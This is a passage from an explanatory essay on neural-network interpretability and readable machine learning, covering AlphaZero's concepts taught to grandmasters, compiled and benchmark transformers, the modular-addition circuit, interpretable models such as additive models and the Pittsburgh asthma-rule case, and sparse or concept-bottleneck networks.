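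Four of the world's best players took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and had to find the best move. They then saw AlphaZero's move for the same puzzles and part of its calculations, but no description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

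| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. On one concept, improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, a player solved none of the four puzzles at first and two of the four later. In one puzzle, the player moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's defence, which let White give up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever".

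Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces over material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but not in another puzzle afterwards. To describe the new concepts, the researchers measured how they related to known ones, including Stockfish's hand-written terms. For example, the concept about restricting the opponent was linked to Stockfish's term for space.

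### How much did the players learn?

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machines can guide discovery and teaching even at the highest human level. The scores are encouraging, but four players and 52 puzzles per round are not much evidence, and one player improved by only a single puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty varied, so the second set of puzzles may also have been easier.

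A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. The researchers trained some student networks on random positions to separate learning a concept from general improvement. Nobody gave grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games to see whether their scores rose just as much. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so players could have improved by getting used to its style, such as its tendency to give up material. At least one participant, Kramnik, had already studied its games closely.

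Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a magazine article that raised a further doubt. The players' comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves, but it is hard to judge how fully they understood them. The original study supports this doubt, because in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players had learned the concept but fell back on more familiar strategies. Perhaps they had learned to notice a type of move without understanding when it works.

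The knowledge was also never put into words during the lesson. It started as weights in a network, and the players learned it from examples, much as an apprentice learns by watching an expert. Some of it may therefore be tacit in the players, as it was in the program.

### From chess to other fields

A language model might have human concepts because it learned from human writing, but that cannot explain why AlphaZero has them. In the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath's team concluded that researchers should expect to find humanly understandable concepts in a wider range of systems. One game cannot show how wide that range is. Chess has only six kinds of piece and a small board, and its players' ideas may be close to the only efficient way of thinking about it. The same might not be true of the weather or the behaviour of cells, so a network that predicts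 them could learn different concepts from the ones people use.

Researchers in most other fields also lack a ready-made list of concepts. Stockfish's programmers had turned "king safety" into a formula that can score 100,000 positions automatically. Nobody has an equivalent formula for whether a child looks ill, so researchers probing a medical network for that concept would need physicians to label the examples.

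The case for deleting Stockfish's readable evaluation is similarly specific to chess. The developers mainly wanted a strong program, and they could play 100,000 games to measure a loss of less than half a percentage point. A hospital cannot test a diagnostic program this way, and it may need to explain a decision to a patient or a court. It could reasonably accept a much larger loss of accuracy to keep a system its physicians can question. Programs have also learned readable decision trees for some chess endgames, so learned chess knowledge does not have to be unreadable.

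Teaching through puzzles may be the hardest part to transfer to science. A grandmaster can win with a move they cannot justify, but as Newsroom America reports, scientists would probably be dissatisfied if they could not fully explain their methods to their peers, and science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. The physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand. He calls this a "dystopia of future science", but thinks new tools, possibly using AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. The mathematicians who studied knots had an easier task, because they could state and prove the relationship themselves.

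## Is a network easier to read when people set its weights?

When Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network, they changed both the source of its knowledge, from people to training, and the form, from formulas to a network. Either change could have made the program harder to read. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing trained networks with networks whose weights people set, either by converting a program into weights or by choosing the numbers themselves.

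### Compiling a program into a transformer

RASP is a small programming language in which each operation corresponds to part of a transformer. Some operations work on each token separately, as an MLP does, and others gather information from several tokens, as attention does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a standard transformer without training.

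Their main example calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The program needs three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1. For each token, the second line compares positions to select that token and all earlier ones. The third line averages the marks of the selected tokens.

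Tracr works out which values each variable can take, then translates the operations one at a time. The first line becomes an MLP that writes the mark into the residual stream. The other two become a single attention head. The "select" line determines where the head looks, by giving all the selected tokens the same high score so that they share the attention equally. The "aggregate" line determines what the head copies from them. For "xacx", leaving out a marker that Tracr puts at the start of every text, the attention pattern is:

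| Token doing the reading | Attention to x | to a | to c | to x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| c | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| x | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

In the last row, only the two "x" tokens have a mark of 1, so the head adds ¼ and ¼ to get ½.

The compiled model keeps 14 numbers for each token, and the compiler labels every number. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. Two of the model's four blocks do nothing, because the design must start with attention and end with an MLP. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled models often have more layers than they need.

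### A right answer to check against

Researchers who think they have found a circuit in a trained network usually have no independent record of what the network does. Lindner and colleagues compare this to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar object. With a compiled model, researchers can compare an interpretability method's results with the program the model was compiled from. A compiler can also produce many pairs of programs and weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes training a model on such pairs to translate weights back into RASP.

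But compiled models differ from trained ones in ways that make them easier to read. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and that these models have no superposition. An interpretability method could do well on them and still fail on an ordinary network.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only one new matrix to do the compression. The letter-counting model still worked almost perfectly with 6 dimensions instead of 14. It dropped inputs that were unnecessary for the task, such as whether a token was "a" or "b", and stored some of the others in overlapping directions.

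The compressed version of a number-sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its intermediate values no longer matched those of the compiled model. The compiled model had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the place as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer reliably described the compressed model's values, even though people had written the program and training had adjusted only one table.

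### Training a network to follow a known program

For their benchmark, InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead trained networks from scratch, forcing each component to carry out an assigned part of a known program. For the letter-counting task, they might assign the marks to a particular MLP, then run the network on "xacx" with that MLP's activations replaced by those from "aaaa". Making the same replacement in the program turns every fraction to zero, so training penalises the network unless its answers also become zero.

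This is not enough to guarantee the circuit, because components with no assigned role may also influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore replaced the activations of those components as well and penalised any change in the output. They kept training until the main models passed both tests every time on new data. The benchmark has 86 small networks, and the weights of the one they examined most closely were distributed much like those of a normally trained network.

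The known answer is less complete than it is for Tracr, because it specifies which component handles which variable but training still decides how. It may also be slightly wrong. When the team set activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from another input, some components outside the official circuits mattered a great deal. Zeroing can put a network in an unnatural state, so the test may be at fault, but the team acknowledged that the circuits might not be entirely correct.

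### How well do the methods do?

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this kind to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They then used each discovery method to rank the network's connections by importance. A method scores 1 if it ranks every true connection above every false one. Random rankings should average about 0.5, and in practice they scored 0.44. The best method, which estimates effects from gradients averaged over several steps, scored 0.81.

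Patching every connection individually measures each effect exactly, but it scored only 0.28, even though it was among the best methods for the same task on GPT-2. The team had used fewer examples because the method is slow, and testing connections one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition using this benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both helped.

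More recently, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, counted the mistakes that different methods made on 17 InterpBench tasks. Depending on the method, the average circuit had between 2.8 and 3.6 wrong or missing connections, and most of these were missing ones. Their own method looks for statistical relationships among recorded activations, without changing the network. Its simpler version was about as accurate as the gradient method, with 3.2 errors against 3.0, and took a third of the time. Three errors is a lot for InterpBench circuits, which have only about two components on average.

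After researchers find the connections, they still have to explain them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 of these circuits with the components already identified. An agent observed each component, proposed a function for it, and tested the idea by changing the network. It then chose one of five labels for the component's role. In the letter-counting circuit, for example, the MLP is an "indicator" and the attention head is an "aggregator".

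The best agent chose the right label 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The best result for identifying a circuit's overall task was 83%, but written descriptions of the components scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents' first guesses usually fitted their observations, and more of the failures came from inadequate tests or broken code. These agents used models from early 2026 or before, so current models may do better.

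Khan and colleagues also tested agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model. The agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly. The agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro had been best at identifying tasks on the benchmark, but here it described only one component correctly. It often mistook signals correlated with the answer for causes of it. Good scores on networks whose workings are already known may therefore not carry over to other networks.

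Researchers usually score circuits by faithfulness, which they measure by replacing the activations outside the circuit. This replacement also changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit may score well because it works on these unusual inputs, even if it poorly describes the normal computation.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by altering known circuits without changing their size. They called one circuit better than another if it matched the model's answers more often on new prompts when the rest of the network's activations were replaced with those from other prompts. In comparisons between the known circuit in one InterpBench model and altered versions of it, the worse circuit got the higher score on the usual measure 1% of the time when the replacements came from other prompts, and 72% of the time when they were zeros. With zeros, the worse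 circuits that scored higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better ones.

In ordinary language models, the worse of two circuits found by the same method scored higher 13–24% of the time, even when the replacements came from other prompts. Better search methods cannot fix this, because the better circuit may still score lower after a method finds it. Geng and colleagues' own standard is also based only on answers, so a circuit that does better by it may still have the wrong wiring.

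Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as an easy test because they think methods that fail on it will not work on large models either. That is probably true in general, but they also found that their training procedure left the benchmark's networks with very small gradients, so some gradient-based methods may do worse on them than on ordinary networks.

### Rebuilding a learned circuit by hand

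People can also work out how a trained network does something, then write replacement weights based on their theory. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for curve-detecting neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. They theorized that the network builds curve detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges.

One of the researchers wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, without copying the original weights. The team then tested the hand-made and learned curve detectors on artificial curves of various radii and orientations, and the two sets responded in approximately the same way.

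Setting the weights by hand is a demanding test of understanding, because the programmer could not have worked out which numbers to write from a vague theory. However, the hand-made detectors did not handle colours and textures well, while the learned ones can. Some of the learned circuit's complexity was therefore useful, and the replacement is easier to read partly because it does less.

### How a network learned to add

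The best-understood algorithm that a network learned without human guidance is one for addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. A programmer would add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and found that it had learned to use trigonometry.

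The network represents each number as a position on a circle. With 113 steps around the circle, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3. Adding the angles gives 477.9 degrees. A full turn returns to the same point, so this is the same position as 117.9 degrees, which represents 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113.

A network works with coordinates rather than angles, so it stores a number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the size of a step. It can get the coordinates of the sum from two standard identities:

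cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP approximately calculate these products. The network then has to give every possible answer c a score. Applying the first identity to a + b and −c gives

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so they can be weights in the last step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

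With steps of 3.19 degrees, the neighbouring answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network avoids this by using several circles with different step sizes. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used w = 2πk/113 with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. Each circle still gives some wrong answers a high score, but those answers differ from circle to circle. An answer 8 too high scores 0.998 on the k = 14 circle but only about 1.4 on all five together.

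### Testing the explanation

A formula that fits a network's outputs might still be a poor description of what happens inside, so Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the network's output scores. The loss, originally only 0.00000024, rose sharply when they removed any one of the five key frequencies, but removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

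The team found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple single-frequency formula. This fits the argument in Cammarata's 2026 essay that people can understand most neurons directly. Replacing the activations of all 433 with their formulas increased the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy.

The theory also predicts that the last step uses just ten directions in the neurons' activations, one cosine and one sine for each key frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (ln 113, or about 4.73).

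For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network mostly memorised the answers. It then gradually built the trigonometric circuit while the memorised answers were still there, so someone who inspected it at that stage would have found both methods. Its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly only later, when it removed most of what it had memorised. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains mathematically how two-layer networks come to use such frequencies from random starting weights, through a process it compares to a lottery.

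### Another way to add on a circle

Even a thoroughly tested explanation of one network may not apply to the next. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks similar to the one Nanda's team studied often learn a different method. It called the team's method the Clock and the other the Pizza. When a network's width or attention strength was changed, the method it learned could switch abruptly. Many networks contained several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side.

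The Pizza algorithm also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, it would add 8 and 6 by finding the point halfway between them, which lies towards 7. For 0 and 2, the halfway point lies towards 1. Both sums equal 2 on the clock, and both halfway points are on the line through the centre from 1 to 7. The halfway point of every pair that adds up to 2 falls on this line, so the network can get the answer by recognising the line.

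Unlike the Clock, this method has trouble with numbers that are opposite each other. The point halfway between 10 and 4, for example, is the centre of the clock, which is on every line and so doesn't identify any one of them. With 113 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and for those the network has to rely on circles with other step sizes. The two methods can therefore give the same answers with different degrees of confidence. Quine described the same situation for grammar, where several sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, but here researchers can also examine the network's internal workings.

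Whether these are two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm covers the different solutions. If so, an explanation at that level would apply to more networks but leave out some of what happens in each.

### Rival accounts and compact proofs

Adding on a circle is a simple case of what mathematicians call a group operation, and combining shuffles of five cards is a harder one. One shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and a network can learn to predict which. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

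*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the trigonometric explanation to such tasks. It proposed that a network represents each shuffle as a table of numbers, much as it represents an amount to add as a rotation, and combines two shuffles by multiplying their tables. A rival explanation relied on cosets, certain classes of shuffles such as all those that move the third card to the top. If the first shuffle moves the third card to the top and the second moves the top card to the bottom, the combined shuffle moves the third card to the bottom. A network that tracks enough facts like this can identify the result without multiplying tables.

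Patterns in trained networks supported both accounts, so researchers needed a stricter way to compare them. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee the network's accuracy with less computation than running it on every input. For addition, if the scores depended only on a + b − c, as the trigonometric account implies, checking one pair of inputs would be enough, because every other pair would give the same scores in a different order.

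Real scores deviate slightly from the theory. If the right answer leads the runner-up by 1 in theory, and no actual score is off by more than 0.4, the lead can shrink by at most 0.8, so the network must be right on every pair. It is hard to prove the 0.4 limit from the weights without running all the pairs. An explanation that is vague or leaves out something important will produce a guarantee that takes too long to calculate or is too weak to be useful.

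In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found further structure in networks trained on group operations and used compact proofs to test their explanation. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a resemblance between a formula and some activations. But it shows only that the explanation is good enough to guarantee a certain accuracy, and a different explanation might guarantee it too.

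### The medium or the missing author?

The compiled letter-counting model is a transformer, and people can follow every step of it, so knowledge made of weights and activations can be readable. The labels help, but so does giving each variable its own dimension. Someone who lost the labels could probably recover most of them by trying different texts and watching which of the 14 numbers changed.

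Training removes this second advantage as well as the first. The person who wrote the compressed sorting model's program could explain the program, but not the new way the model stored a position. InterpBench suggests that a trained network can follow an author's plan, at least in its main components, if developers enforce it. Even then, discovery methods without access to the plan make several mistakes in very small circuits.

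It is also harder to know when an explanation of a learned network is complete, because nobody chose its weights. Tracr's designers know that two blocks of the letter-counting model do nothing. In the addition network, 79 neurons did not closely follow the single-frequency formula, and researchers had no design to consult, so they had to find out by experiment whether those neurons did something else. Nanda and colleagues say this work took a significant amount of manual effort. A network with slightly different settings may need a new investigation.

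Small trained networks seem hard to read mostly because of the encodings that training chooses and because no author can explain them, and much less because their knowledge is stored in weights. The same comparison is not possible for a large language model. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile one from a program, because someone would first have to write down everything it does.

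## Can machines learn knowledge in a form that people can read?

A network's loss function does not normally reward readability, so training settles on whatever encoding predicts best. For more readable results, developers can choose a type of model that people can inspect whatever it learns, or force a neural network into a simpler structure during training. They can also try to translate a trained network into rules, formulas or code. Recently, large models have also become able to write out what they find as a proof or a program.

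### Trees, curves and logic programs

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and a learning program chooses the questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 pneumonia patients died. If someone picks a patient at random twice, each time from all 100, the chance of getting one who died and one who survived is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. The program looks for the question that lowers this chance the most, on average, within the resulting groups. Asking whether the patient is over 65 might separate 40 older patients, 16 of whom died, from 60 younger ones, 4 of whom died. The chance is then 0.48 in the older group and 0.12 in the younger one, for a weighted average of 0.27. The program keeps splitting each group until further questions stop helping. A physician can then follow any patient through the tree from the first question to the prediction.

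An additive model gives each input its own score and adds up the scores:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability, g converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve that the program learns for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a function it learns for a pair of inputs. People can plot each fⱼ as a line graph and each fᵢⱼ as a heat map. For example, if the starting value is −2.5, being 80 years old adds 0.9, and rapid breathing adds 0.6, then the total is −1, which converts to a 27% risk of death. The one-neuron fever classifier is the simplest case, with one input and a straight line for its curve.

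Programs can also learn rules that describe how things change. *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that reads a short sequence of observations and constructs a theory to explain it. For a lamp that goes on, off, on, off, a suitable theory would be that the lamp starts on, anything on will be off at the next step, anything off will be on at the next step, and nothing is both on and off at once. Running the theory from the beginning reproduces the observations, predicts the fifth and fills in any that are missing. Facts persist until something contradicts them, so without the rule for switching back on, the lamp would stay off. The rules can mention only variables, not particular objects, so the system cannot explain a sequence by listing exceptions.

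The system did about as well as people on sequence puzzles from intelligence tests. But its inputs were tiny, less than 300 bits each, and people supplied some knowledge of each subject, such as the order of the alphabet. Evans and colleagues concede that learned logic programs become less readable as they grow and fill with terms the machine invented. They still expect even a large program to be easier to understand than a large table of numbers.

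### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* recounts. The team wanted to identify pneumonia patients likely to develop severe complications, so that the others could recover at home. It trained several kinds of model on hospital records, and neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, one of which recommended sending patients with asthma home.

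Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. The hospital knew this and sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did so well that they had fewer recorded complications than other patients. The rule that asthma lowers risk was therefore true of the data, but it could have killed people if the hospital had used it to decide which patients to admit. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the episode in 2015, were certain that the neural networks trained on the same records had learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it in the networks' weights.

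Caruana's team then trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the effect had a separate term. In the example above, an asthma term of −0.4 would reduce the patient's risk from 27% to 20%. A physician who sees that term on a chart can object to it, and an engineer can set it to zero without changing the curve for age.

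The physicians recognised the mistake because they already knew that asthma was dangerous. A misleading term for a condition they knew less about might have looked like a discovery. Readability let them compare the model with their own knowledge, but it did not guarantee that the model was right.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

According to Nautilus, a DARPA program manager once summarised the field in a chart that placed deep networks at the accurate but obscure end and decision trees at the less accurate but more understandable end. Dmitry Malioutov, an IBM researcher, faced this trade-off when he offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

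In a 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, a learned list of three rules based only on age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

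She also argued more generally that, for many problems, many different models are almost equally accurate. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple, and the only difficulty is finding it. There is good evidence for the first claim. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of the same image, language and medical models, changing only the random starting weights. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary tests but differed much more on stress tests, such as tests on unfamiliar kinds of data, so they had not all learned the same thing. This does not establish that a collection of similarly accurate models includes one simple enough to read. Caruana's results support her argument more directly, because his additive model predicted deaths from pneumonia slightly better than a random forest, which combines hundreds of trees and is very hard to follow.

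Rudin's case is harder to make for images and language. A pixel in the top left corner may belong to a cat's ear in one picture and to the sky in the next, so a curve for that pixel would mean nothing. Rudin and her colleagues therefore built an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. When it identifies a bird, it can show a similar wing or beak from those pictures as evidence. On a test with 200 species of bird, it was about 80% accurate, compared with 89% for the best ordinary networks at the time. Combining several such classifiers narrowed the gap but gave people several sets of comparisons to check. The comparisons also may not show whether the model matched two wings by colour or by shape.

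Nobody has built a decision tree or a short list of rules that can translate or write nearly as well as an ordinary language model.

People can sometimes make a model for a hard problem readable by designing its inputs themselves. In a 2008 study, researchers drew on climate science and explored the data to design three quantities for detecting clouds in satellite images of the Arctic. A simple statistical method then used these quantities to classify the images accurately. The model is easy to read because people supplied knowledge that a network would have had to learn from the pixels. This approach needs experts who know which quantities to construct, and they have to start again for each subject.

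### Do readable models help their readers?

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, proposed three standards for learning systems in 1988. The weak criterion requires only that a system use data to improve its later performance. The strong criterion also requires the system to express what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion adds that people who receive those symbols must do better at the task than people who have only studied the data.

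GPT-J meets the weak criterion, and a decision tree can meet the strong one. Only an experiment with people can show whether a system meets the ultra-strong criterion. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves improved, but they received no symbolic statement of what it had learned, and the study had no comparison group, so their improvement does not show that AlphaZero meets this criterion.

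In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published experiments with learned logic programs. Participants could not work out one relational concept from examples, but they applied it correctly when given a definition that a machine had learned. A relational concept, such as being a grandparent, depends on how things are connected. In another experiment from the study, people understood programs less well when the terms had meaningless names. This gives some experimental support to Wentworth's argument about labels, although the complexity of the program also mattered.

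In 2021 Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found that machine-learned explanations could also do harm. They taught people a simple two-player game, with and without rules that a program had learned. Some rules improved people's play, while others left them playing significantly worse than people who had learned unaided. The team proposed that a rule helps only if it is simple enough for a person to take in and takes less mental effort to follow than the method the person would otherwise have used. A correct, short and readable rule can still fail to help if it makes the player examine many more positions than a rough habit would.

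Another series of experiments, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested whether a clear model helps people catch its mistakes. About 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. Some saw a clear model, which showed how it calculated each prediction from the apartment's features, while others saw a black box that made the same predictions. People who saw a clear model with two inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow the predictions any more closely. People who saw a clear model were also worse at noticing when it was badly wrong about an unusual apartment.

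The researchers suspected that the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself. Showing a formula beside every decision could have the same effect. The risk is smaller with the way the Pittsburgh team used its rules, because the physicians examined them for anything odd before anyone relied on them. A hospital could check an additive model in the same way and then show the doctors on the ward only the prediction.

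### Networks with fewer connections

Readable models cannot replace language models, so some researchers have tried to train networks that are easier to analyze. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the most extreme models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one computation over many neurons.

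The team trained small models on Python code and chose simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, then studied what remained. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the text. The model learned this circuit in training, and people can follow it almost as easily as the letter-counting program that Tracr compiled.

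Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. It does this partly by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and found that long lists did make the model close too few brackets. This successful prediction is much better evidence for their explanation than its fit to the examples it came from.

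Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the whole model larger improved both its ability and its readability. However, the team could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple, whereas GPT-J has about six billion weights. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two, but their results were preliminary.

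Another approach is the concept bottleneck, in which the network first scores its input on named concepts and a simple last step uses only those scores. For a film review, the concepts might include "praises the acting" and "complains about the length". If their scores are 0.8 and 0.5 and their weights are 2 and −1.5, the total is 1.6 − 0.75 = 0.85, and the model classifies the review as favourable. A person who thinks the reviewer did not mind the length can change the 0.5 to zero, which raises the total to 1.6.

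Chung-En Sun and colleagues applied this to language models in work presented in 2025. Their models classified text about as accurately as ordinary ones. Generating text is harder because no list of concepts covers everything a sentence might need, so they added a second, unlabelled channel and trained that channel not to carry information about the named concepts. In early 2026, the American startup Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a much larger model of this general type, with eight billion parameters. It divides its internal signal into concepts that people named in advance, concepts discovered during training, and a remainder.

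The unlabelled channels limit how much people can read, and so do the network's earlier layers. Named scores can explain how the last step reached its answer, but not how the earlier layers computed a score such as "praises the acting". The scores also may not mean quite what their names suggest, because networks can encode extra information in their exact values, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021. For example, a score of 0.53 instead of 0.50 for "complains about the length" might also signal to the last step that the reviewer enjoyed the music.

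### Translating a finished network

If a network already exists and works well, people may prefer to translate it into a readable form. Trepan, an early method that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in the 1990s, grows a decision tree as usual but trains it on the network's outputs instead of the true answers. It can also generate new cases and run them through the network, so it does not run out of examples in the lower branches.

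The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the translation gives the same answer as the network. On four problems, including heart disease and the voting records of members of Congress, Trepan's trees matched the networks' answers on 86% to 96% of new cases. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful tree also copies the network's mistakes.

A tree with 96% fidelity to the network can still leave out what people need to know. If 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma, a tree that ignores asthma could still agree with the network on at least 95% of patients, and people reading it would not learn that the network had the dangerous rule. Rudin argues more broadly that if an explanation of this kind always agreed with the original model, people could use it instead of the model, and if it does not always agree, it is sometimes wrong about what the model does. She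 also told Nautilus that a complex model may have many possible explanations, and asked whether people just pick the one they "want" to be correct.

Symbolic regression produces a formula instead of a tree. A search program combines variables and constants using operations such as addition, multiplication and powers, and looks for a formula that is short and accurate. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables, so Miles Cranmer and colleagues (2020) first trained a network whose structure divided the problem into smaller ones. The network predicted how densely matter surrounds each clump of dark matter in a simulated universe, using information about neighbouring clumps. The team then searched for formulas that described what each part of the network had learned, and combined them.

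On the data used for fitting, the formula had an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.063 for the network, so translating the network into a formula lost some accuracy. The team had also set aside the fifth of the clumps with the densest surroundings, and on these the formula's error was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network. Most of the detail the formula left out seems to have applied only to the range of data used for fitting, so a formula that reproduced the network exactly would have generalized less well.

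The result could also be a computer program. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward, on 62 simple tasks. A network that has learned to add binary numbers digit by digit, for example, needs to store only whether to carry a 1, so its hidden states may form two tight clusters. The method replaces each cluster with a symbol, records which symbol follows which, and searches for a short Python program that does the same. It produced a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. The networks could learn all the tasks, so in the other 30 cases the method failed to translate what the network had learned. These networks were also far smaller than GPT-J.

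### Proofs and programs that models write

A large model can put some of what it has worked out into words, mathematics or code. People may be able to read the result even if they can't read the model. Duede and Davey, for example, imagined an opaque model writing a proof for a transparent program to check. Since the autumn of 2026, mathematicians have had hundreds of real cases to study.

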